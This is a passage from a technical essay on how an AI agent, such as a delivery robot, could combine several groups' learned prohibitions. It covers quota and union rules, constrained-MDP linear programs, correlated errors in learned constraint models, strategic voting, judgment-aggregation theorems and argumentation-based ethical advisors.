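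A safeguard that works for outright bans has to depend on the length of the task. If a policy uses $T$ different situation-action pairs and at most a share $d$ of the groups forbids each one, then at most a share $Td$ of the groups rejects the policy. Guaranteeing that most groups accept it therefore requires $d < 1/(2T)$. For a policy that uses 50 pairs, fewer than 1% of the groups may forbid any one of them. With a hundred groups or fewer, that means no group may forbid any of them, which is the union rule. A majority vote on each pair therefore shows less about whether people would accept the agent's overall behavior as the task gets longer.

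One argument for voting on items is that people may find it much easier to judge one shortcut than a fifty-step plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a similar choice for groups that want a correct conclusion. They can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion directly, and the better procedure is roughly the one in which people vote on what they judge well. But this argument concerns accuracy, and in the shortcut example nobody has made a mistake.

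### Computing the best permitted policy

The rules also differ in how hard it is to find the best policy they permit. Write $\rho(s,a)$ for the occupancy measure's entry for situation $s$ and action $a$, with later visits counting for less. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard linear program for an agent with several soft constraints. With costs and upper limits, it is

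$$\max_{\rho \geq 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a \rho(s',a) = \beta(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a) \quad \text{for every situation } s',$$

$$\sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,\rho(s,a) \leq \xi_i \quad \text{for every group } i.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta(s')$ is the chance of starting in $s'$, $P$ gives the transition probabilities and $\gamma$ is the discount on later steps. The equations require the agent's visits to each situation to equal its starts plus its arrivals there. Each group adds one inequality with its own cost $c_i$ and limit $\xi_i$. To ban something outright, the designer sets the corresponding entry of $\rho$ to zero.

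The solution gives the policy directly. In each situation, the agent chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')},$$

and in situations it never reaches, any choice will do. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states the facts that make this work for tasks of fixed length. Every list that satisfies the flow equations belongs to some policy, the lists form a convex set, and expected reward is linear in them.

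The union rule requires solving only one linear program, which includes every group's inequality. For a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves per cell, the program has 648 unknowns and 81 equations, and nine groups add only nine inequalities. An item-by-item vote on outright bans also requires only one program, whatever the quota. The designer counts the votes on each state-action pair, sets the unknowns for the banned pairs to zero and solves the program.

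A policy-level intersection rule permits whatever at least one group accepts. This set need not be convex, since, as the hospital example showed, a mixture of two policies that each satisfy one group may satisfy neither. No single linear program can describe such a set. The designer can instead solve one program per group, using only that group's constraints, and keep the policy with the highest reward. More generally, a policy-level quota of $q$ requires $n - q + 1$ groups to accept, and the direct method solves one program for every possible set of that many groups:

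$$\binom{n}{n-q+1}.$$

This gives one program for the union rule, $n$ for the intersection rule, 126 for a majority of nine groups, and about 155 million for a majority of thirty. More efficient methods can skip many of these programs, but policy-level majorities are hard to compute in general.

Tercan and Ozay point out that the best policy under soft constraints can depend on where the agent starts, so a designer whose agent works in many places may have to solve the program again when the starting points change. With outright bans, removing the banned actions and any dead ends leaves an ordinary decision process, in which one policy is best from every permitted start.

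### Averaging the groups' limits

With soft constraints, a designer can also average the groups' costs and limits and impose a single inequality. If $J_i(\pi)$ is the policy's average cost to group $i$, the requirement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(\pi) \leq \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i.$$

Averaging permits more policies than the union rule and fewer than the policy-level intersection rule, though either difference can be zero. A policy that meets every group's limit also meets the average, so averaging permits everything that the union rule does. A policy that exceeds every group's limit has a total cost above the total limit, so it fails the average too. Averaging therefore permits only policies that meet at least one group's limit, all of which the policy-level intersection rule also permits. Averaging needs only one linear program.

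The drawback of averaging is that one group's slack can offset another group's excess. Suppose A and B each accept an average cost of at most 0.2. A policy with a cost of 0.35 for A and 0.05 for B averages 0.2 across the two groups, so it passes, although it goes well over A's limit. The effect is worse when A has a ban, meaning a limit of zero. If B's limit is 0.4 and the policy's cost for B is zero, averaging allows a cost of up to 0.4 for A. Averaging reduces to the union rule only when every group's limit is zero and costs can't be negative.

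The result also depends on units. If A counts each violation as 10 instead of 1 and raises its limit from 0.2 to 2, its own constraint stays the same. But in the first example the average cost is now 1.78 and the average limit is 1.1, so the same policy fails. Dividing each group's cost by its limit would fix this, but that can't be done when a limit is zero. The union and intersection rules don't depend on units because they never compare one group's costs with another's.

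### Learning errors with nine groups

Learning errors hurt some rules more as the number of groups grows. Suppose there are nine groups, with one learned constraint model each, and each model independently has a 20% chance of misclassifying any given action. If every group actually permits an action, the union rule still bans it whenever at least one model errs:

$$1 - 0.8^9 \approx 0.87.$$

The intersection rule misses a universal prohibition with the same probability, because a single model that overlooks it is enough. Majority rule errs only if at least five models do:

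$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{9-k} \approx 0.02.$$

With three groups, the corresponding figures were 49% and 10%, so adding groups makes the extreme rules worse and the majority rule better. The difference compounds over multiple steps. If errors are also independent from one step to the next, a three-step route that every group permits remains permitted about 0.2% of the time under the union rule and 94% of the time under the majority rule.

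This is Condorcet's argument for majorities, known as the jury theorem, with constraint models as the jurors.

The best quota depends on how bad it is to miss a prohibition compared with banning a harmless action, so it isn't always a majority. Suppose harmless actions and universally forbidden ones are equally common, and nine models are each right 80% of the time. Majority rule then has the lowest expected loss as long as missing a prohibition is less than four times as bad as banning something harmless. If it is between 4 and 64 times as bad, a quota of four votes is better. The union rule is best only if a missed prohibition is more than 16,384 times as bad.

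Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this kind of choice on 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The models approved or rejected items with known right answers, such as factual claims and computer programs. Choosing the threshold according to how serious a wrong approval is compared with a wrong rejection, while treating the models as independent, cut the average loss from 60.25 under majority rule to 52.50. Accounting for correlations between the models' errors cut it further to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from weighing the two errors, which a designer can do without elaborate statistics.

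### When the errors are not independent

Models that never influence one another can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such overlap to common causes, including shared evidence and ways of thinking. Learned constraint models often use the same algorithm and assumed reward, and train on recordings of similar scenes, so they may all miss the same ban.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of such overlap, also with nine voters. The voters were language models from seven families, which classified how pairs of sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the voters' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

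$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, and all nine models would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 items instead of 51. These models classified sentences rather than learning prohibitions, but nine constraint models learned by a single algorithm could easily be more alike than nine language models from different companies.

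To see how this would affect the quota rules, suppose that in 39% of cases all nine constraint models give the same verdict, which is wrong 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent in the other cases. These assumptions produce the correlation that Kohli measured.

| Error | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Union bans a harmless action | 87% | 61% |
| Union misses a universal prohibition | 0.00005% | 8% |
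| Majority errs, either way | 2% | 9% |
| Intersection misses a universal prohibition | 87% | 61% |

The second row is the most worrying. The union rule misses a universal prohibition about once in two million cases if errors are independent, but about once in thirteen if they are correlated. Designers who choose the union rule for safety are relying on at least one model detecting the danger, which is much less likely if the models tend to miss the same dangers. Li and Hai prove a general version of this result. In their model, correlation weakens the protection that a unanimity requirement gives against bad proposals.

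Adding more groups doesn't solve the problem either. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, the probability that its majority is wrong approaches the probability of a situation in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right. If the models are right 88% of the time in nine tenths of situations and 8% of the time in the rest, their overall accuracy is 80%, but the majority of a thousand models would still be wrong in about a tenth of situations.

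### When the groups really disagree

All these calculations assume that the groups agree on whether to forbid the action. If five groups forbid it and four permit it, each of the nine models estimates a different fact, which is whether its own group forbids the action. A model that disagrees with the majority may then be accurate. The jury theorem applies only to questions of fact, so it can't determine which group is right.

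The designer could define the correct answer as whatever most groups hold. This makes the question factual again, but the 2% error rate no longer applies. If five groups hold one view and four hold the other, and each learned model has an independent 20% chance of getting its group's view wrong, the models' majority vote matches the true majority only 61% of the time. The vote is therefore reliable when the groups nearly agree, but not much better than chance when they are closely split, which is when it matters most.

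The union rule has a different problem here. It bans an action 97% of the time if exactly one of nine groups forbids it, but also 87% of the time if none does, so a ban is very weak evidence that any group objects.

### Relaxing limits and asking people

When the union rule leaves no permitted policy, a designer can loosen the limits. For soft constraints, another linear program finds the smallest amount $t$ by which all the limits must rise for some policy to satisfy them. Suppose two groups want a robot to use different corridors, each at least 60% of the time. No schedule does both, but lowering each demand by 10 percentage points permits an even split. Tercan and Ozay note that relaxing a constraint never lowers the best achievable reward. Once some policy is feasible, their analysis also shows that loosening a limit by a further $\delta$ raises the reward by at most $\delta$ times that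 limit's dual value, which comes from solving the linear program. If A's limit has a dual value of 3, loosening it by 0.1 adds at most 0.3. The designer can then see which limits restrict the reward most, though a high dual value doesn't make it fair to loosen that group's limit first.

An outright ban can't be partly relaxed, but the designer can raise the quota. If C forbids waiting, raising the quota from one to two gives majority rule, and the delivery robot again passes behind the seated person. This breaks B's prohibition, even though C's extra ban caused the deadlock. A rule that relaxes every group's bans at once can therefore override one group's ban because of another group's strictness.

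The agent can also hand the decision to a person. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a rule from Mozannar and Sontag, under which a system defers when a human expert is more likely to be right than the system. If a model is 80% sure that B permits an action and a member of B would be right 95% of the time, the agent should ask that member. This is a sensible way to correct learning errors, but when the groups really do conflict, the person has no more accurate answer and must choose between them.

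Deferring has practical limits too. The agent usually has to do something while it waits for an answer, and C has forbidden waiting. It may also have to ask often. With nine groups and independent 20% errors, the union rule bans all five of the robot's options about 49% of the time even when nobody objects to any of them, and a person would have to settle each of those cases.

### Lotteries that every group accepts

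Randomizing can help when each group judges the agent by its average behavior. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study a setting with a fixed menu of options and a number of stakeholders. Each stakeholder $i$ gives every option $s_j$ a value $u_i(s_j)$ between 0 and 1 and has a minimum standard $\tau_i$. A lottery chooses option $s_j$ with probability $x_j$, and the stakeholder accepts it if its expected value is high enough:

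$$\sum_j x_j\, u_i(s_j) \geq \tau_i.$$

When each stakeholder's standard is treated as a soft constraint, the union rule permits any lottery that everyone accepts. The paper's example has three stakeholders and three options.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
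| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Each option falls below at least one stakeholder's minimum, but a lottery that picks the options with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% satisfies all three stakeholders. No lottery works when two stakeholders each want at least 60% of the probability on a different option, as in Choo and colleagues' example, which has the same numbers as the corridor dispute.

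If the designer knows all the values and minimums, a linear program finds an acceptable lottery or shows that there is none. Choo and colleagues study the case where stakeholders only answer yes or no to proposed lotteries. To learn one stakeholder's standard, their algorithm first asks about each option by itself. It then mixes a rejected option with an accepted one and uses binary search to find the mixture at which the answer changes. With $m$ options, $m - 1$ such mixtures determine the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable lotteries. This takes on the order of $m \log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions if all values and minimums are multiples of $\varepsilon$. The restriction is necessary because, with arbitrary real numbers, there might be exactly one acceptable lottery, and no finite series of yes-or-no answers could always identify it.

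To avoid learning boundaries unnecessarily, the algorithm proposes a lottery and asks the stakeholders in turn whether they accept it. When someone rejects it, the algorithm learns that person's boundary and proposes a new lottery that respects all the boundaries learned so far. It stops when everyone accepts or when no lottery respects all the known boundaries. For $n$ stakeholders, this takes at most on the order of $n^2 + nm\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions.

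A randomized version works well when there are few policies to choose from and many stakeholders. In each round, it learns the boundaries of a small random sample of stakeholders, computes a lottery over policies, asks every stakeholder whether they accept it, and doubles the sampling weight of those who reject it. The most demanding stakeholders therefore soon enter the sample. When $n$ is much larger than $m^3 \log n$, the algorithm learns only a small fraction of the boundaries in expectation.

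Predicting who is likely to object can further reduce the number of questions needed, and the answer remains correct even if the predictions are bad. Learned constraint models could therefore be useful for predicting which groups will reject a proposal, while the groups themselves still make the decision.

The method is also useful when no acceptable lottery exists, because some set of at most $m$ stakeholders then has incompatible demands, however many stakeholders there are. With three options and ten thousand stakeholders, the designer can identify three or fewer whose standards conflict. Choo and colleagues recommend changing the set of options in that case, for instance by adding a safer one. The obvious alternative is to look for a lottery that as many stakeholders as possible accept, but this is NP-hard even when the designer knows everyone's values.

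If the union of the groups' outright bans leaves the agent without a choice, lotteries don't help. A group that rejects any chance of a forbidden option accepts only lotteries over options it permits, so a lottery that every group accepts would need options that all of them permit, and none exist. Lotteries also add nothing to the linear program over occupancy measures, which already considers randomized policies. They help a designer who has been choosing among a few fixed policies and hasn't considered mixing them.

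Even with soft standards, this works only for a group that cares about averages. In the example, stakeholder 2 gets an option worth 0.2 to them a quarter of the time, although their minimum is 0.7. That may be tolerable for a robot that makes a hundred deliveries a day, but it is much harder to defend for a decision the agent makes only once.

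## Theorems on voting over rules, and alternatives to counting votes

The calculations so far assume that each group reports its list of prohibitions truthfully. But a group that knows how the designer will combine the lists may get an outcome it prefers by reporting a false one.

### When honesty pays

*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) identifies the rules that remove this temptation. In its setting, $n$ voters choose a subset of $K$ objects. Each object has its own family of winning coalitions and is included if one of them supports it. Adding voters to a winning coalition never makes it a losing one.

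If the objects are possible bans, the chosen subset is the agent's list of prohibitions. A quota rule is the case in which any $q$ groups form a winning coalition for any ban. Committees also allow less even-handed rules, such as one that passes a ban on touching people with A's vote alone, or with the votes of B and C together.

The theorem is that, if preferences are separable, voting by committees is the only kind of rule under which every subset of the bans can win and no voter gains by misreporting. Preferences are separable when a voter thinks adding a ban improves a list exactly when they would want that ban by itself, whatever else is on the list. Voters then can't gain by misreporting under voting by committees, because a vote on one ban affects only that ban and the voter's opinion of it doesn't depend on the others. It is harder to prove that no other kind of rule meets both conditions.

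Separability is plausible if the groups care about the list itself. It fails if they care about what the robot does, because the robot takes the highest-reward option that remains. Suppose that group A permits passing behind a seated person (c) but would rather the robot shared a lift (d), and likes waiting (e) less than either. With a and b off the table, the effect of banning c depends on d:

| | d permitted | d forbidden |
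|---|---|---|
| c permitted | robot takes c | robot takes c |
| c forbidden | robot takes d | robot waits |

So A wants a ban on c if the lift is available and opposes one if it isn't. Under majority rule, the honest lists forbid a and b, and the robot takes c. If A falsely adds c to its list, A and B form a majority against c, and the robot takes the lift, which breaks C's prohibition instead of B's. C can't undo this because it already votes to permit c. It could only withdraw its vote against b, but that would send the robot between two people talking, which C also forbids.

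Groups are also tempted to misreport under the other rules, but in different ways. Under the union rule, a single group can rule out an option, so exaggeration is even easier. Under the intersection rule, a false ban works only if every other group has banned the same action, but a single group can lift a ban by falsely claiming to permit the action. In the example, the only action on every honest list is a, cutting through the queue, so the robot interrupts the conversation. If A minds the interruption more than queue-cutting, it can claim to permit queue-cutting, and the robot will cut through the queue.

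A different voting rule won't fix this in general. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters may rank the outcomes in any order and at least three outcomes can win, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof, meaning that it never rewards misreporting. In *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, Massó and Barberà characterize the strategy-proof procedures for cases where some subsets are infeasible, such as a list of bans that leaves the robot nothing to do. They still assume separable preferences, so the result doesn't cover A's case.

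When the ballots are recordings of behavior, members of A can vote dishonestly by changing how they act while being recorded. They could avoid passing behind seated people, which is easy in a staged demonstration but much harder to keep up over years of ordinary driving records. They may not need to pretend if they also prefer the lift for themselves, because a learner that assumes they pursue the reward will infer from their choice that c is banned.

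### Rules that depend on one another

Voting by committees lets any combination of objects win, but rules are often logically linked, so some combinations are inconsistent. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) study judgment aggregation, the problem of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on linked propositions.

Suppose everyone agrees that the delivery robot must stay out of the break room if the room is private and robots must stay out of private rooms, and not otherwise. The groups judge as follows:

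| | The break room is private | Robots must stay out of private rooms | The robot must stay out of the break room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each group is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where one majority of three judges can find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant breached it, while only one judge finds the defendant liable. In List and Pettit's strongest example, which has the same pattern as the three shortcuts, a majority of workers accepts each of three reasons for giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device, yet every worker rejects the trade.

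Their theorem shows that majority voting isn't the only culprit. It concerns any procedure that meets three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every combination of rational individual judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter who holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every proposition.

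If the propositions include $P$, $Q$, "$P$ and $Q$" and the negation of "$P$ and $Q$", no such procedure always gives a rational result. A rational result is complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation) and consistent, and it includes whatever follows from the judgments it contains.

The proof works because anonymity and systematicity together give the same verdict to any two propositions with the same number of supporters. If the number of people $n$ is even, let half of them accept "$P$ and $Q$" and the other half its negation. Then either both pass, which is inconsistent, or both fail, which is incomplete. If $n$ is odd and at least three, let one person accept both $P$ and $Q$, one only $P$, and one only $Q$. Of the rest, half accept both and half accept neither. Now $P$, $Q$ and "not both" each have $(n+1)/2$ supporters, so all three pass or all three fail. If they pass, the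 group's judgments are inconsistent. If they fail, completeness requires the group to accept "$P$ and $Q$" while rejecting $P$, which is also inconsistent.

Groups that want consistent judgments therefore have to give something up. They can appoint an authority, which breaks anonymity. They can vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, which breaks systematicity and requires agreement on which propositions are the premises. Or they can accept only what wins special support and leave other matters undecided. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, show that this last option helps little, because conditions that would otherwise produce dictatorships produce oligarchies when the group only has to accept what its judgments imply.

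A happier possibility is that the groups' views line up. List and Pettit report that majority voting is consistent if the number of voters is odd and they can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side of all its opponents. The majority's judgments are then those of the voter in the middle. The robot's three groups satisfy this condition on their original lists in the order B, A, C, so majority rule gives exactly A's list. (A can still gain by lying, as above, because getting its own list adopted isn't the same as getting the robot's action it likes best.)

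### Quotas that stay consistent

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, determined how high the quotas must be to rule out contradictions. Let proposition $p$ pass if at least $m_p$ of $n$ people accept it. Call a set of propositions $Z$ minimally inconsistent if its members can't all be true, but dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. "The room is private," "robots must stay out of private rooms" and "the robot may enter the break room" form such a set. The quota rule is always consistent exactly when

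$$\sum_{p \in Z} m_p > n(|Z| - 1) \quad \text{for every such } Z.$$

A consistent person accepts at most $|Z|-1$ members of a minimally inconsistent set $Z$, so $n$ people give those members at most $n(|Z|-1)$ acceptances in total. If the members' thresholds add up to more than that, the members can't all pass. If every proposition has the same threshold $m$, the condition becomes $m > n - n/z$, where $z$ is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set.

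In the break-room case, $z = 3$, so the threshold must exceed two thirds. Three groups would have to be unanimous, and nine would need seven votes. If six of nine groups think the room is private and three think it isn't, neither view passes, and whoever writes the robot's default decides what it does in that case.

Bans are much easier to combine when there are no logical links between them. The only possible contradictions are then between forbidding an action and permitting it, and the two cannot both pass if forbidding takes $q$ votes and permitting takes $n-q+1$. Every quota rule, including union and intersection, therefore gives a consistent list. If the only link is that at least one of $m$ options must stay permitted, the $m$ bans form a minimally inconsistent set, and the condition gives the same quota as counting permissions did earlier.

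Letting thresholds differ between propositions sometimes makes the result complete as well as consistent, but the thresholds needed can be extreme. Dietrich and List consider a government that votes on whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to act against it, and whether having such weapons would require action. The only quota rule that always gives a complete and consistent result requires unanimity to find that the weapons exist, but only one vote to act and one to accept that such weapons would require action. Dietrich and List call this "a questionable aggregation rule." If the third proposition is instead that action is required if and only if the country has such weapons, no quota rule can guarantee a complete and consistent result.

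Committees often avoid contradictions by voting in sequence and letting earlier decisions bind later ones. In the break-room case, voting first on the two premises keeps the robot out. If the groups instead vote first on whether the robot may enter the break room and then on whether the room is private, they let the robot in and must conclude that robots may enter private rooms, although two of the three groups disagree. Dietrich and List prove that the order makes no difference in any case only if the ordinary quota rule's judgments were already consistent and included everything they imply.

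They also show that sequential rules whose outcome depends on the order are open to strategic voting. If the premises are decided first, B can get the robot into the break room by falsely denying that the room is private. Ordinary quota rules don't have this weakness, as long as each voter prefers results closer to their own judgments. That assumption plays the same role as separability, and it also fails when voters care mainly about what the agent does next.

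### What Arrow's theorem covers

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings. Groups that vote on a list of independent bans don't rank anything, so the theorem doesn't show that such a vote must fail, however long the list is. *Aggregating sets of judgments*, a 2004 sequel to List and Pettit's earlier paper with the same main title, compares their theorem on linked propositions with Arrow's and concludes that neither is a trivial corollary of the other.

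Arrow's problem returns when the groups rank the options that remain. After majority rule has removed a and b, the following rankings would all fit the groups' original lists:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | d | c | e |
| B | e | d | c |
| C | c | e | d |

One majority prefers the lift to passing behind the seated person, a second prefers passing behind the seated person to waiting, and a third prefers waiting to the lift. Whatever the robot does, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative. An item-by-item vote avoids this cycle because the reward function, not the groups, ranks the permitted options, so the person who wrote it has more influence than one would expect from the ballot.

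Dietrich and List apply their framework to rankings by treating each comparison, such as "d is better than c," as a proposition. A cycle through $k$ options is then a minimally inconsistent set of size $k$, and by their formula a threshold above $n - n/k$ prevents cycles. With three groups and three options, the vote must be unanimous. The groups in the table don't all agree on any pair, so this rule gives the robot no guidance on what to do.

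### One vote per group or one per person

All these theorems take the voters as given. With learned prohibitions, the designer has to decide whether the voters are the groups or their members, and this choice can reverse the result. Suppose A has 20 people, B has 70 and C has 10, and everyone agrees with their group. B then decides any majority vote among members, but A and C can outvote it if each group has one vote.

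| Option | Groups against | People against |
|---|---|---|
| (a) cut through a queue | 3 of 3 | 100 |
| (b) pass between two people talking | 2 of 3 | 30 |
| (c) pass close behind a seated person | 1 of 3 | 70 |
| (d) share a lift | 1 of 3 | 10 |

If each group gets one vote, the majority forbids b and allows c, so the robot does c, which 70 people forbid. If each person gets one vote, the majority forbids c and allows b, so the robot does b, which 30 people forbid.

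The simplest argument for counting people is that it treats everyone equally. The result also doesn't depend on where the designer draws the group boundaries. If each group gets one vote instead, and the designer splits B into three groups because its members live in three cities, then three of the five groups forbid c and the result flips without anyone changing their mind. This is a serious worry when an algorithm forms the groups. The method of Qiao and colleagues assigns recordings to types of demonstrator, and splitting one type in two would give its members a second vote.

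One reason to count groups instead of people is that B has 70% of the people. Under a majority of people, B's list always wins, and the votes of A and C never change the result. If the prohibitions are part of how a community lives, its members may reasonably object to losing every vote because there are fewer of them. There is also a statistical reason to count groups. When one learned model represents all of B, its 70 votes are a single estimate, so one mistake about B's prohibitions changes the robot's prohibitions. The number of recordings doesn't show how many people are in a group either, since it may only reflect who agreed to wear a camera.

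Weights in between don't necessarily help. Weighting each group by the square root of its size, as is sometimes proposed for unions of countries, gives B 8.4 votes against 7.6 for A and C together, so B still decides everything. Using both counts is more promising. If the agent must avoid whatever a majority of groups or a majority of people forbids, it avoids a, b and c and takes the lift, which only C's ten members forbid. This is still voting by committees, because extra supporters never defeat a ban, so Barberà and colleagues' theorem covers it. However, it is stricter than either count alone, and with more disagreement it could leave the robot with very little to do.

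### Arguments instead of votes

Some researchers reject counting votes altogether. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes an advisor inside the machine that weighs the reasons of the machine's stakeholders, the people and institutions its behavior affects. The advisor first applies the union rule on prohibitions by looking for an action that every stakeholder considers ethical. If it finds none, software "avatars" that carry the stakeholders' rules begin to argue.

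In the paper's example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. Five arguments bear on the last choice:

- The law's argument is that the smoking is illegal, and illegal behavior calls for the police.
- The parents' argument is that bad behavior is for them to deal with, and once they know, the house shouldn't call the police.
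- The manufacturer's argument is that it should do good to its customers and therefore not report them unless the law requires it.
- The child's argument is that if the smoking is medical, it doesn't count as illegal.
- An observation indicates that the smoking is recreational.

The law's argument conflicts with those of the parents and the manufacturer, so each side attacks the other. The child's argument attacks a step in the law's reasoning, but the observation defeats the child's argument. The system then looks for the largest sets of arguments that don't attack one another and can counter every attack from outside. It finds two such sets, one containing the law's argument and the observation, and the other containing the observation and the arguments of the parents and the manufacturer.

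The system chooses between the two sets of arguments by comparing the values behind them. Liao and colleagues assume that legality ranks highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, and health. Under their democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value behind the other set, it has one that ranks at least as high. The law's set wins because legality ranks first, so the house calls the police, even though two of the three stakeholders oppose this. If responsibility ranked above legality, the parents' set would win. Under the elitist principle, another way of comparing the sets, they tie because both include health, the lowest-ranked value.

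Resolving the conflict therefore depends on the order of values, which someone has to supply. Liao and colleagues suggest that users could set it for a system that can't do much harm, and that certification authorities will probably provide it when they approve a product. They call the choice of ordering an open challenge that may need another layer of argument. They also worry that the process could be unfair, because a stakeholder who writes its rules after seeing everyone else's may have an advantage.

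*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, explicitly rejects majority rule and replaces the single value ordering with four stages. The advisor first considers each stakeholder's arguments separately, then all the arguments together. Next it combines the stakeholders' rules, so that one stakeholder's rule can supply a premise for another's. If conflicts remain, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the situation.

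The paper's running example is a smart speaker in Norway whose recordings suggest a serious danger to the public. When the advisor combines all the arguments, the conflict between collecting data without permission and reporting the threat, on one side, and protecting users' privacy, on the other, remains unresolved. Combining the rules makes the conflict worse, leaving three incompatible sets of duties, because the manufacturer's rule that it does business in Norway and the law's rule about such businesses together create a new duty to comply with European data protection law. In a variant where the law instead permits the company not to protect privacy, combining the rules resolves the conflict, and the speaker reports the threat.

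In the original case, the last stage decides the outcome. The precedence rules put the law above the manufacturer for any device that collects data, and above the user when there is a danger. The law's arguments then defeat both data collection without permission and the privacy objection, so the speaker reports the threat and complies with data protection law. Without a danger, the user would outrank the law. Such rules are more flexible than a fixed ranking of stakeholders, but the paper assumes they are given and says only that their source depends on the domain.

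*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the architecture for agents that learn from rewards. It is attractive for them mainly because it keeps each stakeholder's rules separate, which makes the whole system easier to modify, and because arguments may be easier to explain to people. But prohibitions inferred from behavior don't fit it well. A recording can show that B's members never pass behind seated people, but not why. Without a reason, the other stakeholders can rebut only the ban itself, and the system resolves the conflict directly by its priorities.

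### Adding exceptions

Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, try to merge stakeholders' rules without ranking the stakeholders. A Horn expression is a set of if-then rules, each with one or more conditions and a single conclusion. They assume that people state rules too broadly and would accept exceptions if someone raised them.

In their example, a police robot finds a child smoking in a supermarket. One stakeholder says the robot should call the police if there is illegal activity. Another says it should call the parents if a child is responsible. Everyone agrees it shouldn't do both. The algorithm keeps the second rule unchanged and narrows the first to illegal activity by an adult, following the legal principle that specific laws override general ones.

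The merged rules can't contradict one another, each must derive from some stakeholder's rule, and a nontrivial part of every stakeholder's rule must survive. If the original rules are already compatible, the algorithm must keep them all. Ozaki and colleagues prove that a solution exists, and that their algorithm finds it quickly, when no rule in the combined set follows from the others, the rules aren't circular, and each clash can be resolved by an exception. If any of these conditions fails, there may be no solution.

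The third condition excludes the hardest cases. If one stakeholder wants the police called for any illegal activity and another wants the parents called for any illegal activity, neither rule is more specific, so there is no exception to add. The dispute over c is similar if B forbids passing behind any seated person and A insists on always permitting it. The method works well when groups have overlooked each other's special cases, which is probably common, but it can't settle a disagreement about the same case.

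Specificity is also a priority rule, because it implicitly favors whichever stakeholder writes the narrower rule. A stakeholder who wants the parents called in every case has a better chance of prevailing with a rule about children than with the general rule it actually wants. Someone must still supply the shared background knowledge, including which actions count as incompatible.

### Selecting rules that fit together

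Instead of rewriting rules, an authority can keep some and drop others. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, were thinking of cities that invite citizens to propose regulations. Madrid's website had more than two thousand proposals at the time. The authority marks pairs of rules that are incompatible, pairs that could substitute for each other, and pairs in which one generalizes the other. For each rule $i$, a variable $x_i$ is 1 if the authority adopts the rule and 0 if it doesn't. A solver then finds

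$$\max \sum_i r_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \leq 1$$

for every pair that shouldn't appear together, where $r_i$ measures how much rule $i$ represents. A further constraint stops the solver from adopting all the special cases of a general rule at once. The problem is NP-hard, but standard optimization software can solve it.

The paper's example has five rules for an airport border. The first lets all passengers cross freely, the second makes everyone register a passport, and the third makes everyone fill in a form. The fourth requires the form only from locals, and the fifth only from visitors. If each rule counts equally, four pairs of rules tie for first place. One of these pairs lets everyone cross freely and makes locals fill in a form, which looks contradictory. The solver allows it because the authority marked free crossing as incompatible with a form for everyone,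 but not with a form for locals.

The choice of weights affects the result just as much. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues also suggest counting a general rule as representing the special cases it covers. The form for everyone then scores 3, every permitted pair scores 2, and the form wins by itself. They extend the program to include the cost of each rule and the moral values it supports. The regulatory authority chooses among these criteria, so it still sets the priorities, and the method makes them explicit.

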